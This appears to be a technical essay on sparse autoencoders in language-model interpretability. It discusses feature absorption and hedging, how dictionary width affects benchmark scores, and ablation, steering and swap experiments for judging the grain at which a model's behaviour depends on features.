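Suppose a text mentions an apple, a banana and a pear, and α² is 0.5. The boundary is then 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75. It is better to use a single fruit latent if the penalty per latent is above 0.75, and three latents if it is below. With only two fruits, the boundary rises to 1.

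The formula agreed with a direct comparison of the two costs to within about 5% in 30 artificial settings. SAEs trained on such data switched strategies near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries contained both a parent latent and latents for the children's separate parts, a mixture the formula doesn't cover.

The evidence from a real model is less direct. The researchers took families of related nouns from WordNet, a lexical database, and estimated a boundary for each family in Pythia-160M. They expected families with low boundaries to have dictionary directions closer to what their members share than to the individual members. On families set aside for testing, the correlation was −0.61 in one layer and −0.91 in another, where −1 would be a perfect fit. However, they developed this measure after their preregistered one gave a correlation of +0.41,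 the opposite of the prediction. They traced that failure to differences in family size. Testing on separate families makes the later result more credible, but it covers only one small model.

HiPACE's boundary is also of little use for red and scarlet. If only one child is present, k is 1 and the parent latent has no advantage, since it saves nothing and adds an error. A patch can't be both scarlet and crimson all over, so shades always fall under this case. The formula applies to features that can occur together, such as several fruits in one passage. It doesn't predict the gap at "short", where a child latent fires instead of its parent. HiPACE recognises this difference, but attributes such gaps to the penalty on the sum of activations. Chanin and colleagues' experiments with SAEs that lack this penalty suggest a broader cause.

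### Dictionaries that are too narrow

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider, but small dictionaries are prone to hedging, in which a broad latent takes in part of a narrower feature. A small dictionary is therefore not necessarily a safer place to look for a broad feature.

Suppose the SAE has only one latent for the parent and child from the first example. If that latent points along the parent's direction, it fails to reconstruct the child's part on 5% of inputs, and the average squared error is 0.05. Tilting the latent towards the child reduces the average error to a minimum of 0.038, when the direction contains about 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent. The trained SAE in *Feature Hedging* learned a matching proportion of about a quarter.

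The tilted latent fires at 0.97 when the parent feature is alone and at 1.20 when the child is also present, even though the parent is equally strong in both cases. The SAE with one latent therefore overstates the parent when the child is present, while in the SAE with two latents, the parent latent is silent on those inputs. Neither dictionary has a latent that fires equally in both cases, as the parent feature does.

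Unlike absorption, hedging comes from the reconstruction error and doesn't require a hierarchy. In experiments by Chanin and colleagues, a single latent blended features that merely tended to occur together. A strong sparsity penalty could prevent this, because the blended latent also fired when the second feature occurred alone. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty didn't help. An SAE with a latent for each feature recovered both correctly. Once the dictionary was large enough, only a strict or nearly strict hierarchy caused problems.

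*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives hedging from a condition on what a dictionary leaves out. If an optimal dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the dog latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. Together with the condition on pairs of latents, this means that adding a labrador latent replaces one distortion of the dog latent with another.

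A case from Gemma-2-2B suggests what hedging looks like in practice. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with 8,192 latents, then added one more and continued training. The new latent came to fire on references to CSS files, which set the appearance of web pages. Among the old latents, the one for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link to such files, lost the most of the new latent's direction. Since "rel" can also introduce other things, the old latent had probably been covering both the general attribute and its most common use.

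But not every blend is a mistake. Shi and colleagues observe that a model may itself merge features that usually occur together. In that case, a blended latent describes the model correctly, even though it doesn't match a person's list of separate concepts. To tell whether a blend is a mistake, we would need evidence about the model's own representation, such as whether the model ever treats "rel" and CSS files differently. The change in the latent doesn't provide that evidence.

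### A red latent that is off for scarlet

Anything that has a determinate property, such as being scarlet, also has the corresponding determinable property, being red. If latents corresponded to properties, the red latent would therefore be on whenever the scarlet latent was, and absorption of the red latent by the scarlet one would be impossible. When the scarlet latent is on and the red latent is off, either the model doesn't represent scarlet things as red or the dictionary doesn't capture that it does.

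In the toy experiment, the dictionary misses a parent feature that is fully present in the activations. The researchers built the data so that every input with the child feature also had the parent. Measuring such an input along the parent's direction gives exactly 1, the same as when the parent is alone, but the parent latent gives 0.

In Gemma-2-2B, the probe serves the same purpose, but its success needs more interpretation. Chanin and colleagues fitted the probe to 80% of their tokens and ran their tests on the other 20%. A probe fitted to some S words would have little chance of recognising others if the model had only unrelated directions for individual words, so its success suggests that the model has a general feature for S. For "short", the ablations also rule out the possibility that the probe found information the model carries but never uses. The evidence is weaker for the other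 tokens counted in the absorption rate, because the researchers checked that the absorbing latents affected the output but didn't remove the S direction from each one to see whether the effect disappeared.

These results bear on the broad property's place in the model. They don't depend on whether the narrow property is a true determinate of the broad one, and "short" is not. Absorption requires only that the broad property is always, or nearly always, present when the narrow one is, and that their directions add. A latent for red squares can therefore absorb the red direction too, since red squares are always red.

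A dictionary with absorption still contains traces of the broad feature in the mismatch between its encoder and decoder. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers could use this mismatch to identify hierarchical features in a model, though they note that such mismatches may have other causes. When the broad property is known in advance, *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends comparing the latent with a probe, much as the absorption test does.

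Without such a check, the label on a broad latent can lead to false explanations. A latent that seems to mean "red" may detect "red but not scarlet". If we cited that property to explain why Sophie pecked at a crimson patch, we would imply that she would have ignored a scarlet one. Ablation can also mislead. Setting latent 6510 to zero on "short" changes nothing, because it is already zero. A researcher who stopped there would conclude that the general S feature played no part in the model's answer, even though the answer depends on the S direction inside latent 1085.

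## Which grain the model's behaviour depends on

The ablations on "short" traced one answer to a general S direction, although a narrow latent supplied that direction. Other behaviours may depend on coarser or finer properties. If one dictionary size had the right grain for all of them, SAEs of that size should do well on most tests, and the best size shouldn't vary much between tests.

### Benchmark scores by width

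In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, mostly on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. They trained all their own SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. They also scored Gemma Scope SAEs with between 16,000 and a million latents. Four of their tests measure how well a few latents capture a concept.

*Sparse probing* works much as it did for first letters, but here a classifier predicts each label from a single latent, the one whose average activation differs most between texts with the label and texts without it. The 35 labels cover professions, product categories, sentiment, news topics, and human and programming languages.

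*Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier trained on biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so it relies on gender as well as profession. The researchers set the latents most tied to gender to zero, then test the classifier on men and women in both professions. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that this achieves. If accuracy rises from 60% to 74%, and a classifier trained properly on profession would reach 95%, the score is 14/35, or 0.4.

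*Targeted probe perturbation* uses several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists. The researchers ablate the latents most relevant to one class and compare the accuracy lost by that class's probe with the average lost by the others. If the dentist probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 5 on average, the difference is 15 points, or 0.15.

*Unlearning* tests the language model itself. The researchers pick latents that fire often on texts about dangerous biology and rarely on Wikipedia, and set them to large negative values whenever they fire. With a good SAE, this makes the model fail questions about dangerous biology but keep at least 99% of its accuracy on other subjects.

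The table gives the trends for ordinary designs, along with three other scores from the benchmark.

| Test | What a good score shows | Effect of a wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions preserved | The reconstruction keeps what the model needs to predict text | Better |
| Automated interpretability | A language model can predict from a description when a latent fires | Better |
| Sparse probing | One latent tracks a label | Little difference |
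| Spurious correlation removal | A few latents carry an unwanted cue | Worse in most designs |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Different classes have separate latents | Worse in Gemma Scope |
| Unlearning | A few latents carry knowledge of a subject | No clear trend, and near zero at every width in the latest layers tested |
| Absorption | A broad latent fires on all its cases | Worse |

The best width appears to depend on the test. The largest dictionary is best for preserving the model's predictions, but a small one is usually better for removing a gender cue with a few ablations. The post announcing *SAEBench* likewise concluded that no single configuration is ideal. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting explains the declines, because a concept spread over many latents is harder to remove by ablating a few.

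Matryoshka SAEs are the main exception. Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, averaging results over three levels of sparsity. The Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure as they grew, while other designs often got worse. According to Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page, their advantage is clearest at 65,000 latents and may disappear at smaller sizes. We would expect this if nested training mainly prevents damage from splitting, since a small dictionary has less of that damage to prevent. These results support the view that one large dictionary can serve several purposes. However, the advantage in removing spurious correlations did not appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents professions and demographic groups less well.

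### Problems with the removal scores

Much of the evidence that wide dictionaries are worse for coarse purposes comes from two benchmarks, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found serious faults in both. When 500 latents were ablated, their scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

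Chanin also used artificial data with known features and built an ideal SAE from those features. With ten latents ablated, the ideal SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal, and targeted probe perturbation scores had almost no correlation with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true features. The targeted probe perturbation scores were also noisy. On a Gemma Scope SAE with 50 latents ablated, the average score was 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable.

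Chanin recommends dropping both tests. A version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable measure in the audit, which did not examine unlearning or absorption. All the SAEs trained on the artificial data had 4,096 latents, so the audit doesn't show which width is best. But it weakens the case that small dictionaries are better for removing a concept. The remaining contrast is that reconstruction improves with width while absorption gets worse.

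Even with better measurement, neither removal test could show that the model's behaviour depends on a concept. Both ablate latents but measure only the effect on a probe, without running the rest of the language model, so a perfect score would show only that the dictionary keeps two concepts apart. Sparse probing shows even less, because it involves no intervention and a high score means only that a latent tracks a label. None of the 35 labels is as fine as a London borough, so the tests couldn't reward a dictionary for having a latent for a particular borough.

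### What else changes with width

Even with perfect scores, a difference between two dictionaries would be hard to attribute to grain. A wider dictionary may do better because its novel latents cover more concepts. Its broad latents are also likely to have more gaps from absorption, so it may do worse on a broad label even if the label's grain suits the model.

Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of every width on the same number of tokens, so the average latent in a wider dictionary had less training. With 80 latents active per token, 500 million tokens produce 40 billion activations, or about 9.8 million per latent in a dictionary of 4,096 but only 610,000 in one of 65,536. Some latents in the wide dictionary may be poor for this reason, and more tokens might improve them.

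The number of latents ablated raises a similar problem. Twenty latents are 0.5% of the smallest dictionary and 0.03% of the largest. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 500 and found that designs without a hierarchy generally still got worse with width, but each comparison used the same number at every width. If a gender latent splits into four, a fair comparison would ablate four times as many latents in the larger dictionary. Large ablations would allow for this, but Chanin found the score least trustworthy for those.

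SAEs being compared also need matching sparsity, and no single setting is best for every test. Karvonen and colleagues found that latents were often easier for people to interpret when few were active, but targeted probe perturbation worked best with an L0 above 400. They suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. Comparisons between published SAEs are even harder to interpret. The ablation study *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) acknowledges that width varied along with training data and training method across the families it compared.

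Some questions have the same answer at very different dictionary widths. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared the effects of a text's script, wording, language and meaning on the latents of Gemma-3-27B. Script mattered most and meaning least, and the results were nearly identical for dictionaries of 16,000 and 262,000 latents. A researcher who needs only this ranking can use either dictionary. But the result covers only which latents fire, not what the model does with them.

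### How reliably latents fire on their own concept

An explanation that cites a latent also needs the latent to fire when its concept is present. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without using a written label. They gave a language model 15 texts on which a latent fires and had it write 10 similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

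On Gemma-2-2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. The average latent failed to activate on about one in 14 of the new texts in the smaller dictionaries and about one in seven in the largest. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven designs from Karvonen and colleagues' collection, including Matryoshka SAEs, so nested training doesn't remove every drawback of a large dictionary.

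These averages exclude latents that fired too rarely or stopped firing when Tian and colleagues shortened the example texts. This removed 51% of the latents sampled at a dictionary size of 65,000 and 79% at a million, so the two averages describe rather different selections. The decline persisted when the researchers controlled for how often latents fire.

A miss may also mean that the new text lacks whatever the latent detects. People who compared the missed texts with the originals rated 79% of them indistinguishable, close to the 83% for texts on which the latent fired. But people can also overlook part of what a latent detects. They could easily do so with Bricken and colleagues' latent for base64 that encodes readable text. A writer who didn't notice the readable-text condition would produce ordinary base64, and the latent would seem insensitive when it was more specific than anyone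 realised.

Low sensitivity can distort tests of proportionality. If a latent stays off in one out of seven cases where the property is present, and the behaviour occurs anyway, the behaviour will seem not to need the property. But the latent may have missed the property, as the S latent did when it failed to fire on "short". Researchers should check sensitivity before concluding that the model depends on something broader.

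### Ablating and steering broad and narrow latents

Interventions on the model itself provide more direct evidence. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Braun and colleagues on the direction along which a layer's activations varied most. After the first position in a text, replacing the value along this direction with its value from another text had no effect on the model's output. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for the direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. Because an SAE can make hundreds of distinctions that barely affect behaviour, a large number of children is not evidence that the model uses the differences between them.

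Ablating a single narrow latent can also lead to the opposite mistake. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, notes that when several latents carry a concept, removing one leaves the rest in place. The model can also recover the information from other tokens. In a preliminary check, ablating one latent rarely changed even a behaviour that the researchers knew was tied to it. When ablating a narrow latent has no effect, other latents for the same concept may therefore be compensating. The study instead steered the model by adding and subtracting each latent's decoder direction.

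Steering a broad latent doesn't control which narrower concept the model will express. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, recall an example from Templeton and colleagues, who raised a latent for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum. When asked how to get to a grocery store down the street, Claude 3 Sonnet then suggested walking across the bridge instead of just walking, though a bridge is only one kind of transit infrastructure. In their own tests on Llama 3.1, Ronge and colleagues found that steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and that latents with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

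*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) compares two dictionary widths using the same model, layers and texts. Duan steered 300 latents from a dictionary of about 32,000 for Llama-3.1-8B, then repeated the experiment with a dictionary of about 128,000. The measures included whether a latent pushed the output in a consistent direction across contexts and how much it disturbed other latents. Statistics computed before steering predicted these side effects at both widths, but using them to choose latents that steer cleanly was less reliable at the larger width.

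In GPT-2 Small, the best predictor was how much similar directions crowded a latent's decoder direction. Splitting creates such crowding, so split latents may be harder to steer cleanly. But Duan sampled latents from each dictionary without pairing broad ones with the narrower ones they split into, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two better explains a given behaviour.

The two latents in such a pairing should also be ablated at the same tokens, chosen in advance. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) points out that in standard ablation tests, the dictionary under evaluation determines where the researcher measures. A broad latent for mathematical prose might fire most strongly on "the", and a narrow one on "algebra", so ablating each at its own strongest token would compare effects at different points in the text.

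### Latents grouped by hand

Researchers who trace circuits often choose the grain after training. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic drew *attribution graphs*, which show how the latents active on one prompt influence one another and the model's answer. The latents come from a kind of transcoder that spans several layers. A graph can contain many latents with nearly the same role, so they merged these by hand into a single node.

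In one example, the model has to complete the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. Three latents fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and the three latents influence the same later nodes, so the researchers treat them as one. If the question were why the model followed "digital" with "camera" rather than "signature", the differences between the three might matter, and merging them could hide the answer.

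This is how the grain should work if it depends on the behaviour being explained. It also lets researchers combine latents into a broad node when no single latent is broad enough. But, as Zhang requires of lower-level explanations, they have to choose the latents independently of the answer. They could select latents that respond to words starting with D, then test the group on new acronyms. They should also check that latents outside the group don't have the same effect, and that those in the group can replace one another without changing the letter.

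Another Anthropic report from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, includes an intervention on such groups. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". The researchers then replaced the activity of a group of Texas latents with that of a California group, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The state affects which capital the model names. The answer was still a capital, which suggests that the choice of state matters less to whether the model names a capital at all. A proper test would compare the total probability of all capitals before and after the swap.

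Attribution graphs leave much unexplained, however well researchers group the nodes. Shi and colleagues report that in one 18-layer model, 39% of the weighted influence passed through parts of the activations that the transcoder did not reconstruct. The researchers who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Swapping one child for another

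The two-part test of proportionality requires an intervention that changes which narrow property is present while keeping the broad one fixed. Shi and colleagues also call for a causal test of whether split latents have distinct roles. No published study appears to have run the full test on latents from dictionaries of different widths, although several come close.

RAVEL, another test in Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark, transfers some latents' activations from one city to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score is higher when the transfer changes one attribute without disturbing the others. But country and language are separate attributes of a city, not broader and narrower versions of one attribute. A good score is also weak evidence about the latents themselves, since Shi and colleagues report 0.73 for SAEs with random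 or nearly random directions and 0.72 for fully trained ones.

Shi and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who calculated a direction for each word in the vocabulary from how changes in the activations affect the model's chance of producing that word. They then swapped these directions between two concepts in a task where the model names a member of a category. The second concept entered the model's top five answers 88% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped only what a sparse set of the directions didn't capture. The experiment shows that the directions control which member the model names, but it doesn't test whether a broader behaviour, such as naming any member of the category, stays the same.

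The invented base64 example, in which letters and digits share a part of 4 and have specific parts of 3 and −3 respectively, illustrates the missing experiment. In an ordinary wide dictionary, where one latent carries both the shared and specific parts of a letter, a researcher could intervene on a letter token in three ways.

| Intervention | Shared part | Specific part | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
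| None | 4 | 3 | Nothing |
| Ablate the letter latent | 0 | 0 | Both properties |
| Swap it for the digit latent | 4 | −3 | Only the kind of character |
| Remove the shared part | 0 | 3 | Only the base64 property |

If the broad property explains why the model continued with base64 rather than English, the swap should leave the total probability of base64 tokens almost unchanged, while removing the shared part should lower it sharply. If the question is instead why the next token was a letter rather than a digit, the swap should make a clear difference. The causal similarity measure of Suvorikova and colleagues can't replace the swap, because it only removes latents where they already fire, whereas the swap inserts a latent where it doesn't fire.

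Real siblings may not carry the shared part equally. If the digit latent's direction had a cosine of 0.6 with the shared direction instead of 0.8, inserting it at strength 5 would reduce the shared part from 4 to 3. A fall in the probability of base64 might then come from the weaker base64 signal rather than the change of character. The researcher would have to measure the shared direction separately, perhaps with a probe, and add back the missing amount. The texts used to find that direction should be different from those in the test.

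The swap may also fail even if the distinction matters, because the model can still get the original letter from earlier layers or other tokens. Swapping at every relevant position would reduce this problem. The edited activation may also be unlike those the model normally produces, since it indicates a digit in a text that contains a letter. One control is to change the character in the text itself and copy the resulting activation into the original run. If this changes the answer and the latent swap doesn't, the dictionary has probably missed part of the difference.

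Researchers could first check the method on the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench*. According to Chanin, the data contain 10,880 features arranged in 128 trees. A child feature occurs only when its parent does, and never at the same time as its siblings. Researchers could add an output that depends on a chosen level of a tree, then test whether swaps in SAEs of different widths identify that level. Because they would know the true features, they could distinguish a mistake about grain from a latent that was missing, absorbed or poorly trained.

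In a language model, the researcher would repeat the swaps with siblings from successively wider dictionaries, keeping the tokens and L0 the same. Each set of narrower latents could replace its parent in one common dictionary, as in stitching, to keep coverage fixed. If swaps between broad siblings changed a given behaviour but swaps between their narrower children did not, the broad siblings would be the right grain for that behaviour, even if a wider dictionary reconstructed the activations better.
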